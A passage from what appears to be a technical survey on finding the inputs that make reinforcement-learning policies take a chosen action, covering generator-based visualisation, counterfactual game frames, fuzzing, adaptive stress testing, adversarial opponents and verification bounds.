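These objectives don't reward an image for looking like a scene. For example, a policy's score might be a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels on an 84-by-84 screen, where each weight is 1 or -1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Drawing a white object of 100 pixels on a mid-grey screen changes each of those pixels by 0.5 and adds at most 50 to the score. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the score adds 353, and the new image is closer to the original, at a straight-line distance of 4.2 instead of 5. Gradient ascent follows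 the direction of steepest increase, so it changes thousands of pixels slightly and never draws an object.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same tendency in networks trained on photographs, where plain optimisation often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. Random transformations made the images for concepts such as "boat" and "cat" recognisably related to those concepts, though exaggerated.

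Rupprecht and colleagues tried several corrections on game-playing agents without success, including penalising total variation, blurring the image, randomly shifting, rotating, scaling and cropping it, and using a published method that smooths the gradient. They suggest that the agents' networks do not learn features complex enough to rebuild a frame. This is plausible, because a Pong agent can play well by tracking a ball and two paddles, so its weights need to contain very little information about the rest of the screen.

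*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* gives similar evidence from robot policies. Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's colours and textures during training so that the policy copes with the real world. The search started from a 64 by 64 pixel image of random noise and took 20 steps. Each step rescaled, shifted and blurred the image, moved it a distance of 0.1 along the gradient, and clamped every pixel to between 0 and 1. For robot arms trained without randomisation, the images that maximised movement were mostly red, the colour of the target the arms had to reach, but otherwise hard to interpret. Poor training cannot be the reason, since these arms reached the target in every standard test. With randomisation, the images had a wider range of colours but showed no more clearly what made the arms move.

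The search's twenty steps of 0.1 can move an image by at most 2, while random noise of this size typically lies about 32 from plain grey, so the blurring probably changed the image more than the gradient did. The policies also have a memory, and some receive joint readings. The researchers set all of these to zero during the search, so the images apply to one posture that the arm may never adopt. They also found that such images can fail to show how important a filter is. One filter in the first layer gave an almost black picture, yet disabling it cut the arm's success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

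### A generator of plausible frames

Rupprecht and colleagues solve the problem by training a second network, the generator, to draw frames like those the agent sees in play. The generator draws each frame from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the search then adjusts this code instead of the pixels.

Their generator is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder compresses a frame into a distribution over 100 numbers, with a mean and a spread for each. Its decoder redraws the frame from numbers sampled from that distribution. Training minimises

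weighted reconstruction error + 0.001 × agent-perception loss + 0.0001 × KL divergence.

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and redrawn frames. An ordinary VAE weights every pixel equally. If the Pong ball covers 2 of 7,056 pixels, the network can leave it out and get only 0.03 per cent of the frame wrong, even though the agent needs the ball to play. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore multiply each pixel's error by its share of the agent's saliency, an estimate of how strongly the agent's output depends on that pixel. They compute saliency by guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that gives cleaner maps of the important regions. If the two ball pixels had 20 per cent of the saliency, they would get 20 per cent of the weight. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

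The agent-perception loss feeds the original and the redrawn frame to the agent and penalises the squared difference between its outputs. This trains the redrawn frame to affect the agent as the original did. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard bell curve. Keeping it small means random codes drawn from the bell curve decode into reasonable frames.

The training set was 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, with one action in ten chosen at random for variety. Training took about four hours on one graphics card. The search then minimises an energy:

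E = T(agent's outputs on the drawn frame) + α × KL divergence of the code's distribution from the bell curve.

T is the target function, which is low when the agent responds as the tester wants. Its gradient runs back through the agent to the frame, and then through the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The second term keeps the code within the range that the generator was trained on. If a number in the code has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of m, the penalty is m²/2, so moving the mean from 1 to 3 raises the penalty from 0.5 to 4.5. The penalty favours ordinary frames, but the results are still optimised examples, not a random sample of likely inputs.

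### Choosing what to search for

To invert the policy for "left", T is simply minus the value that the agent gives to moving left. Rupprecht and colleagues also define targets that involve all the actions at once. These use a soft maximum, which for action values q₁, q₂ and so on is

Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ).

The soft maximum is an average that gives more weight to higher values, increasingly so as β grows. For two actions with values 2 and 5 and β = 1, the soft maximum is 4.86 and the soft minimum is 2.14. Unlike the ordinary maximum, the soft maximum depends on every action's value, so all of them contribute to the gradient.

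| Target | The search tries to | Frames it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Action maximisation | raise the value of one action | the agent rates this action highly |
| T⁻ | lower the soft maximum | even the best action promises little |
| T⁺ | raise the soft minimum | even the worst action promises much |
| T± | widen the gap between the two | the choice of action matters greatly |
| S⁺ or S⁻ | raise or lower the sum of all values | a random action would do well or badly |

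T⁻ targets frames where the agent expects little reward, which need not be dangerous. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that rewards each achievement once. The agent's reward estimate fell almost to zero as it collected achievements. In 89.1 per cent of the pairs tested, replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes. A search for low values on this agent could therefore return a frame showing a player with a full inventory and no threat in sight.

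### Testing the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues tested their generator by having the agent play while seeing only redrawn frames. If the generator leaves out something the agent needs, the agent's score falls. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Frames the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Redrawn by an ordinary VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
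| Redrawn with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Redrawn by the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the ordinary VAE made a winning agent lose, and the full method restored its score completely. In Q*bert, the agent kept less than half of its score even with the full method. The redrawn frames omit or distort something the agent relies on in that game, so a search in Q*bert may miss the situations where it matters.

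A high score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent-perception loss trains the generator to reproduce this particular agent's outputs. In principle, the generator could add faint patterns like those used in adversarial attacks instead of drawing the ball properly, and the agent would play just as well. People therefore still have to look at the frames. The test also covers only redrawn versions of ordinary frames, while a search may end at a code that resembles nothing in the recording.

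If the generator only reproduced stored frames, a tester could search the recording instead. Rupprecht and colleagues compared generated driving scenes with their nearest training frames, counting a pixel as different if any colour channel differed by at least 25 per cent. Of the generated scenes, 99 per cent differed in more than a tenth of their pixels, 73 per cent in more than a fifth and 16 per cent in more than three tenths, so the generator was clearly not copying. But blur and drawing errors also change pixels, so these figures don't show how many scenes contained a new situation. A single example from Seaquest is more informative. The recorded frame whose target-function value was closest to a generated frame's had the submarine in a similar position but the enemies in different places.

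### What the searches found in Atari games

Rupprecht and colleagues applied the method to about 50 Atari games, and people could interpret most of the resulting frames. In Kung Fu Master, a search for frames where the choice of action matters produced one showing a fighter with low health and enemies on both sides. In Name This Game, the same kind of search produced a frame showing a diver close to the pipe that supplies air.

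They also generated reasonable frames for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had failed to learn a meaningful policy. The generator makes the frames look realistic, so their realism is not evidence that the agent understands the scene.

The screens that suggested the Seaquest flaw described earlier, which showed low oxygen for every action, came from action maximisation. This target raises the value of one action without comparing it with the others. The frames therefore showed that the agent rated moving left highly, for example, when it was about to suffocate and surfacing was the only sensible choice, but they did not prove that it would move left. Rupprecht and colleagues then ran games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death, which supplied the missing evidence. Using the margin as the target would have produced frames on which the agent preferred the chosen action.

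The result was more reassuring for an agent trained on the same game with a different algorithm, ACKTR. A search for frames where its choice of action mattered most found low oxygen and nearby enemies, which is when a Seaquest player has the most to gain or lose.

One of three random samples from the search for braking scenes showed an empty road. This suggests a fault, but three samples are far too few to estimate how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

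### Changing one frame instead of inventing a new one

In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) used a generator to make the counterfactual screens described earlier. Methods that worked directly on pixels gave them either an unchanged screen or one covered in "snow". Pasting in parts of other images also works poorly because, they explain, game screens obey the rules of the game, which simple replacements easily break.

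Their solution separates the information on the screen that bears on the agent's decision from the background. An encoder reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and training penalises the encoder if another network can predict the agent's action from them, so that they describe the background. The generator then redraws the screen from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because only the probabilities carry information about the decision, changing them should change only the relevant parts of the screen.

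Setting the probability of the new action to 1 would give the generator an input unlike the agent's usual outputs, and the picture could be unrealistic. Olson and colleagues therefore search for probabilities that the agent might plausibly produce. They take the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer and compress them to 128 with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a network trained so that similar inputs get similar codes. Starting from the current screen's code w₀, gradient descent minimises

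‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − probability of the new action).

The first term keeps the code w close to the original, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. The search then converts w back into action probabilities for the generator.

Small objects were a problem here too. Olson and colleagues ignored any pixel already within about 2 grey levels of the correct value, so that thousands of nearly perfect background pixels would not outweigh a missing bullet. They trained on up to 25 million game states, although a tenth of that was enough for meaningful results. Some screens still showed situations the game's rules don't allow, including a Seaquest screen with two player submarines.

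In a first study, 30 people who were not experts in machine learning rated Space Invaders images on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, the counterfactual screens 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual screens was not statistically significant, but that does not show that they looked equally real. The gap of almost a point suggests that they did not.

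The second study tested whether the generated screens were useful. Sixty people watched videos of two agents with nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. They then looked at screens for both agents and said which agent was faulty. Half saw the generated, altered screens, and the other half saw the most similar real screens on which the agent acted differently, taken from 25 million recorded frames.

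| Altered screens | Correct after the video | Correct after the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% |
| Nearest real screens | 63% | 47% |

Among those who saw generated screens, 60 per cent also identified the exact fault, which none of them had done after watching the video. The nearest real screen often differed from the original in many ways, so people could not tell which difference mattered. The fall from 63 to 47 per cent could have been due to chance.

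The fault was particularly easy to show with this method because the blind agent's ship never moved in any generated screen. The researchers also used a stronger generator setting for the faulty agent to make the changes more visible. The result is good evidence that such screens can reveal an object the agent ignores, but weaker evidence that they can reveal subtler faults.

### Training a generator to produce the action

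Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, criticise this design because nothing in the generator's training directly requires the new frame to produce the new action. They group recorded frames by the action the agent chose and train a single network to translate frames from one group to another, as other networks turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They train it to produce frames that a second network cannot tell from real ones and assigns to the desired action, and to restore the original when it translates a frame back.

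They also prepared the data more carefully, removing duplicates and frames on which the recorded action was random, and balancing the number of frames for each action. On Pac-Man and Space Invaders, their method did better than Olson and colleagues' on several measures, and in their user study it was the best for working out what strategies different agents followed. In one example, a Pac-Man agent avoids the shortest path to a pill, but takes it when the ghost is removed from the screen, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

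This method uses the policy to label the recorded frames but doesn't need the policy's weights. The second network only approximates the agent's choices, so each generated frame must be run through the real policy to confirm that it produces the action.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states. It compares two generated Ms Pac-Man screens on which the agent supposedly moves left. In one, Ms Pac-Man is only partly visible, and in the other she is missing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict backwards in time. Given the action a user expected, the model generates an earlier state from which the agent would have taken that action. In a study, these states made participants better at finding what in the environment had caused a failure.

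Using a generator does not guarantee realistic inputs. Suhail and colleagues trained one using only the responses of a fixed image classifier, without requiring its images to resemble real ones. More than 95 per cent of the images received the intended label, but they looked nothing like the training data. The frames of Rupprecht and colleagues are readable because their generator learned from real observations.

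### Diffusion models

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which is tolerable for Atari screens but less so for a robot's camera. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to generate images that another cannot tell from real ones, produce sharper images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) warns that these networks are harder to train and may learn only a narrow range of images. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time.

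Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, explain how to steer such a model towards a chosen output. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(x | action) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(action | x).

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and moves the image towards realistic ones. The second is the ordinary inversion gradient, computed from the network under study, which moves the image towards ones that produce the chosen action. The formula therefore adds the diffusion model's term to the algorithm at the start of this section.

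Ordinary classifiers and policies have never learned to handle the mostly noisy images in the early steps of diffusion. DiME, the first method to use diffusion for counterfactuals, estimates the finished image at every step and passes that estimate to the classifier. This takes around 1,800 steps per image. Oueslati and colleagues instead build a classifier of human-readable concepts into the diffusion model. For an existing policy, the built-in classifier would guide the image generation, so the tester would have to run the finished image through the policy to check whether it produces the action.

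*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on street photographs that a classifier sorts into "drive forward" and "slow down". The method adds noise to a photograph, then removes it over 60 steps while steering the image towards the other decision. At each step it estimates the clean image in a single calculation and changes only the 10 per cent of pixels where the classifier's gradient is strongest. This makes the method more than 30 times faster than the one it builds on and confines the changes to small areas. The classifier judges single photographs and does not control a car, but the same procedure should work on any driving policy that takes camera images and has accessible gradients.

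*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) starts from an adversarial attack, keeps only the most important parts of its gradient, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a plausible picture. *DEXTER* performs full inversion, with no starting picture. It optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, until the resulting picture strongly activates the chosen output. This produces a description in words as well as an image.

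Work on driving agents has so far used diffusion more cautiously. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits front-camera images to see how a driving model's internal features respond. A vision-language model proposes one change from a fixed list, such as turning a traffic light red or adding a pedestrian, and a diffusion model makes the edit. The procedure doesn't use the driving model's gradients to choose the edit, so it can test only the kinds of change on the list.

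*Look Back* (2026) also generates alternative game frames by diffusion, but these frames show what would have happened after a different action, not what would have caused one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual methods for agents only to simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Tools exist for steering a diffusion model by a policy's action scores, but nearly all published tests are on classifiers.

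### What the generator cannot draw

A search through a generator can find only inputs that the generator has learned to produce. If a generator were trained perfectly on the braking policy's training data, in which no distance exceeds 90 metres, every search for "brake" would return an input for which braking is correct, however many times it restarted. The policy would then seem faultless. Searching the raw inputs with 20 random starts finds the faulty triangle 88 per cent of the time. The raw search is clearly better with two inputs, but with thousands of pixels it returns static, and a generator is needed.

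The frames usually come from the agent's own play, which makes the problem worse. An agent that always dies on the first level provides no pictures of the second. Random actions widen the range a little, so Rupprecht and colleagues made 10 per cent of the actions random, and Olson and colleagues 20 per cent. But random actions will rarely produce an event that depends on a long chain of unusual moves. Researchers can also add frames from other agents or human players, if recordings exist.

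Real generators combine familiar parts of their training frames in new ways, which lets a search find situations that the recording lacks. This ability also produced the screen with two submarines. Better generators make fewer such errors but still make some. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that a VAE whose codes come from a fixed list produced more realistic test images than an ordinary VAE.

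It is hard to interpret the absence of a scene from the results. In one experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, the low-value scenes generated for a driving agent never showed a pedestrian about to be hit. The agent may not assign low value to hitting people, or the generator may be unable to draw such a scene. A tester can check by encoding and redrawing a real frame that contains the missing scene. If the scene survives, the generator can draw it, and its absence from the results is evidence about the policy.

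A generator trained on far more than the agent's own frames, such as Stable Diffusion, can draw snow or a fallen tree even if the agent has never seen either. This lets the tester search a wider range of scenes, but the generator can also draw things that the agent's camera would never record, so the tester has more results to check.

When observations are symbols instead of pixels, people can edit them without a generator. Naderi and colleagues edited Crafter's symbolic states by adding or removing a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. In 95.6 per cent of cases, the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present. Such edits can create combinations that the agent rarely encounters, but someone has to think of each one first.

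## Searching through a simulator

A search that uses a generator can return an impossible situation, such as the Seaquest screen with two submarines. A tester can avoid this by searching over a simulator's settings instead: where the agent starts, how the environment is laid out, or what other agents do. The simulator runs the episode and computes each observation. Every situation this search finds is reachable in the simulator, and the recorded run shows how the agent got there.

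Simulated runs take time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) ran random testing for 12 hours on each of three tasks. It completed about 627,000 runs of a simple task, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, but only 2,377 in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, or about one every 18 seconds. Most simulators also provide no gradients, so a program cannot work backwards from an action to the settings that cause it. It has to try some settings and use the outcome to choose the next ones. This approach, called black-box search, doesn't require the policy's weights.

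### Scoring a run for the target action

A run with settings c gives the policy a series of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. The policy takes the target action at least once if that action's margin m over the others is positive at some step. A suitable score for the whole run is therefore

J(c) = max over t of m(xₜ).

For the braking policy, m is the braking score s. If a tester can see only which actions the policy takes, J can only be 1 or 0, so it gives the search no direction until the search succeeds.

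More complicated events need more complicated scores. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its robustness function measures how far a run satisfies or violates a requirement. "At some point" becomes a maximum over time, "always" becomes a minimum, and "A and B" becomes the smaller of two scores. To find needless braking, when the obstacle is more than two seconds away, one would use

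J(c) = max over t of min(sₜ, dₜ − 2vₜ).

### A mutation search step by step

Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program many randomly altered inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted it to agents. It looks for settings that lower the agent's total reward, because low reward suggests that a crash is near. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) tested a simplified version in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. The loop below follows that version but uses J instead of the total reward.

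1. Draw some settings at random, run each one and store it in a pool with its J.
2. Alter each setting slightly and run it again. The change in J is the setting's sensitivity.
3. Pick a setting from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Alter it at random within the permitted limits and run the result.
5. If J is positive, save the new setting as an answer.
6. Otherwise, if J is higher than it was before the alteration, add the new setting to the pool and measure its sensitivity.
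7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the time runs out.

Suppose the obstacle is another car, 70 metres ahead of the braking policy's car, which travels at 20 metres per second. The policy receives one observation per second until it brakes or five seconds pass. The search varies only the speed of the car ahead.

| Speed of the car ahead (m/s) | Final gap (m) | J for braking | J for needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
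| 22 | 80 | −30 | −30 |
| 25 | 95 | −15 | −15 |
| 26 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 60 | −20 | −20 |
| 12 | 38 | 2 | −2 |

From 22, the search may move to 25 and then 26, where the policy brakes for a car that is 100 metres ahead and pulling away. It may just as easily move to 18 and then 12, where the policy brakes correctly. The run that exposes the fault starts well inside the 90-metre training range and leaves that range only because of what the other driver does.

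The score for needless braking excludes the correct answer but can still mislead the search. A speed of 12 looks more promising than 25 because it scores −2 rather than −15. But the score can never be positive at gaps below 90 metres, so a search that keeps improving on 12 will get stuck.

### How well fuzzers work

Pang and colleagues alter only the starting state, because changing a frame mid-sequence would break its connection with the frames around it. They tested five models, including two that drive in CARLA and one that steers aircraft away from collisions. In 12-hour runs, they found 598 starts that led to crashes. Their full method also keeps starts that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states, as measured by a statistical model of the sequences seen so far.

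Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, it filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of their starting states. They rewrote the method and compared it with random testing on seven tasks, using 5,000 runs per task. The version without the novelty measure always found at least as many faults as the full method. On every task except CARLA, the full method spent more time calculating novelty than testing the policy. Both versions beat random testing on six tasks. All three performed equally on the seventh, a lunar landing task where the policy failed from only about 0.5 per cent of starts.

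Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers and random testing, giving each 12 hours per task. They grouped the crashes by how the agent moved, to estimate how many kinds of crash each method found. The table gives averages over five repetitions for a two-legged walking robot and for driving in CARLA.

| Method | Crashes, walking | Kinds, walking | Crashes, driving | Kinds, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
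| MDPFuzz, updated | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing does well on the walking robot because choosing each test takes no time. Each run in CARLA is slow, so a good choice matters more. There, 15 per cent of MDPFuzz's runs ended in a crash, compared with 7 per cent for random testing, but MDPFuzz's crash count varied widely between repetitions.

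For inversion, the number of kinds of crash found usually matters more than the total number of crashes. MDPFuzz found 291 driving crashes that fell into two groups, while random testing found 157 that fell into about six. G-Model, which uses a diffusion model to create unusual starting points, found the most kinds. Different methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting points, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one designed for variety. They suggest random testing or MDPFuzz for small tasks.

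### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Random testing becomes impractical when the event is rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. The median agent fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need over 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's training had taken.

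They got around this by using records from training, when earlier versions of the agent fell more often. Each run's record gave the starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much random noise affected the agent's actions, and whether it fell. They trained a network to predict falls from the first three. The search then drew 10,000 starting poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. For a driving agent, the search drew 1,000 race tracks at a time, each described by 12 numbers, and counted hitting a wall as a failure.

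| Search | Median runs to a failure, driving | Median runs to a failure, humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Learned predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the poses from which the agent had fallen during training. This took a median of about 10,000 runs, but for one agent none of the old poses caused a fall. An agent can learn to handle the cases it met in training and still fail on others.

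The predictor only has to rank the starting points correctly. If an early, weak version of the agent fails 100 times as often as the final one but from the same starting points, it provides 100 times as many examples for learning the same ranking. But the ranking is useless if the final agent fails in new ways. The same method could also predict a chosen action, though this may be riskier because an early version may take that action in situations where the final one would not.

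### Surrogates for the simulator

A surrogate model is a substitute for the simulator that takes less computation to run. INDAGO trains one on the settings and outcomes in the agent's training log, then searches for settings with a high predicted chance of failure. *FairTest* (2026) reports that INDAGO finds 50 per cent more failures than the previous best method.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate to predict the whole episode step by step, including the observations, the agent's actions and when the episode ends. They gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted the failures it found that were not already in the training log.

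| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing and MDPFuzz found at most four failures on any of the three tasks. For these results, the method used ten copies of its model, which take about ten hours to train for the driving task. A simulator that needs 18 seconds per run could complete 2,000 random tests in that time. The method is therefore most useful when each run takes much more time or money, as with a physical robot.

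The best way to choose settings depended on the task. For driving, Xu and colleagues got the best results by scoring 3,000 random tracks and running the top 50. For parking, they did better by starting from a known failure and following the surrogate's gradient, which allows gradient search even though the simulator has no gradients.

DreamTest's imagined episodes include the agent's actions, so a tester could score them for a target action instead of a failure. But the surrogate only imitates the agent, and its predictions accounted for 64 to 82 per cent of the variation in the real actions, so any setting it suggests still has to be tested with the real policy. Old records need the same check, because when Xu and colleagues reran the parking log with the final agent, more than half of the recorded failures no longer occurred.

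### Finding the most likely path to an action

A search that controls other drivers can nearly always cause a crash. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to the event. A disturbance is anything random in the environment, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. If wₜ is the disturbance at step t, and disturbances are independent of one another, the problem is to

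maximise P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(wₜ), subject to the event happening at step t.

A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives the logarithm of each one's probability as its reward, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the path's probability. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds a penalty α for runs that end without the event, and an optional term to distinguish between those runs. This term could measure how close each run came to the event.

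Suppose the braking policy's car follows another at 80 metres, with both travelling at 20 metres per second. In each second, the car ahead stays at 20 with probability 0.9, or drives at 30 or 10 with probability 0.05 each. Two seconds at 30 widen the gap to 100 metres and make the policy brake needlessly. This path has probability 0.05² = 0.0025 (logarithm −5.99). Correct braking requires five seconds at 10, which is 8,000 times less likely. From this start, the most likely way to make the policy brake within five seconds is to trigger the needless braking at 100 metres.

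The penalty α has to be large enough, above about 5.5 in this example. If the car ahead keeps its speed for all five seconds, the total reward is −0.53 − α. With α = 3 this is −3.53, which is better than −5.99, so the program would learn to avoid the event.

The program that chooses the disturbances can use tree search or policy optimisation, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. The disturbances fix everything random in the simulator, so the same choices always reproduce the same run, as *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains. Lee and colleagues' tree search needs access only to the simulator's random number generator.

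They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. They also ran ACAS X alongside the system it was meant to replace and searched for cases where only ACAS X failed. A tester could use the same comparison to find situations where a retrained policy brakes and the old one doesn't.

Stress testing suits events that depend on a particular sequence of disturbances, which random testing would rarely produce. It needs a believable probability for each disturbance, and a wrong probability can change which path seems most likely. It also looks for a single best path, whereas methods such as RoCUS sample many likely situations.

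### Training an opponent

When other agents share the environment, a search can train one of them to produce the required observations. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this with simulated robots that play games against each other. The policy under test, the victim, stayed fixed. Its opponent learned by trial and error, with a reward only at the end of each game and no access to the victim's weights. The victim could see the position of the opponent's joints, so the opponent could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

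In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games against the runner. The specially trained blocker won 86 per cent, although it fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the runner.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues fixed the victim's observation of its opponent at a typical starting position. The victim then won 99 per cent of games against the special blocker, although it did worse than before against an ordinary one. The blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the victim saw, not by physically getting in its way. Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 per cent of these games, so not just any strange behaviour was enough.

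The method worked less well in other games. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the game, the opponent learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the opponent did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, where it controlled 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. A large number of inputs cannot fully explain the victims' weakness, because *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same weakness in agents with few inputs and a complete view of the state. Researchers later used trained opponents to defeat the strongest Go programs.

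Gleave and colleagues rewarded the opponent for winning, so they did not target any particular action by the victim. A tester who wants a particular action can reward the opponent whenever the victim takes it. The opponent then learns a policy that reacts to the victim, so it is more flexible than a fixed list of disturbances but harder to summarise as a set of situations.

### Objections to searching in a simulator

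Most of these experiments search for failures rather than particular actions, and an odd action often causes no failure. Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs of 100 frames. Forcing one frame per run never caused a collision, and even when they forced half of the frames, only 11.5 per cent of runs ended in one. A search for crashes would therefore miss most odd actions. It would also miss the braking policy's needless stop, which causes no crash unless another car is following.

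This objection applies only to the usual choice of target. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* treats failure as one example of an event of interest, and a fuzzer can use J in place of the reward. However, the published measurements of search effort are for failures, so they are a poor guide to the effort needed to find an action. A common action such as braking may turn up in every run, and the hard part is then finding all the different situations that cause it.

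A search can also return the same failure many times. On the driving task, one of the searches Xu and colleagues tested produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them exactly repeated failures from the training log. The rest could still be nearly identical, because a setting counted as new if any of its numbers differed after rounding to four decimal places. When they grouped the new failures by the car's path, the failures from this search fell into 1.1 groups on average, compared with 4.8 for running the highest-scoring random tracks. Grouping is only a partial remedy because the count depends on how finely one divides the failures, so they repeated the comparison for every total number of groups from 2 to 40.

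Some starts lead to failure under any policy. Uesato and colleagues took their starting poses from another agent's recorded movements and left out runs that had ended in a fall. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. Their method discards impossible starts, but also any real fault the two policies share.

None of these checks shows that the simulator matches the world. A situation the search finds may depend on an unrealistic detail of the physics or the camera images, so a tester should repeat it in a better simulator or, if it is safe, on the real machine. Situations missing from the simulator are harder to deal with. If the braking policy's simulator contained only parked cars and started every run within 90 metres, the gap could only shrink, and no search could reach the faulty triangle. Even in a perfect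 simulator, a failed search would not prove that the policy never takes the action. Manganaris and colleagues class such searches as falsification, which can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out.

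## Computing the whole set of inputs with guarantees

The searches described so far return one input at a time. Finding one proves that the policy can take the target action, but doesn't rule out other inputs that produce it. Proving that a policy never takes an action in some region requires reasoning about every input in the region at once. Verification methods do this by computing bounds on the network's outputs over the region. Some also return the preimage (the full set of inputs that produce the action), or an approximation of it, as a collection of simple shapes.

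### Approximating from inside and from outside

An under-approximation lies entirely inside the preimage. Every input in it produces the target action, but it may leave some such inputs out. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, but it may also include inputs that don't produce the action. The two support different claims:

| Claim | What proves it |
|---|---|
| The policy takes the action everywhere in a region | An under-approximation that contains the region |
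| It takes the action on at least 80% of the region | An under-approximation that fills at least 80% of it |
| It never takes the action in the region | An over-approximation that doesn't touch the region |
| It takes the action on at most 5% of the region | An over-approximation that fills at most 5% of it |

If the action is dangerous, an under-approximation can prove that a whole group of inputs triggers it, but proving that other inputs don't trigger it requires an over-approximation. An empty under-approximation doesn't prove that any input is safe, because the method's bounds may have been too loose to prove that any input triggers the action.

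The volume ratio measures how close an approximation is to the true preimage by dividing the approximation's volume by the preimage's. It is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation. Some papers call it "coverage", although it doesn't measure what the training data covered.

### Exact preimages from linear pieces

A ReLU is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and outputs its input unchanged. Once every ReLU in a network is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function. The inputs that give those settings form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and those that also produce the target action form a smaller polytope inside it. The exact preimage is the union of these smaller polytopes over all combinations of settings. The braking policy has one ReLU, which is off up to 90 metres and on beyond that, and these two settings give the two triangles.

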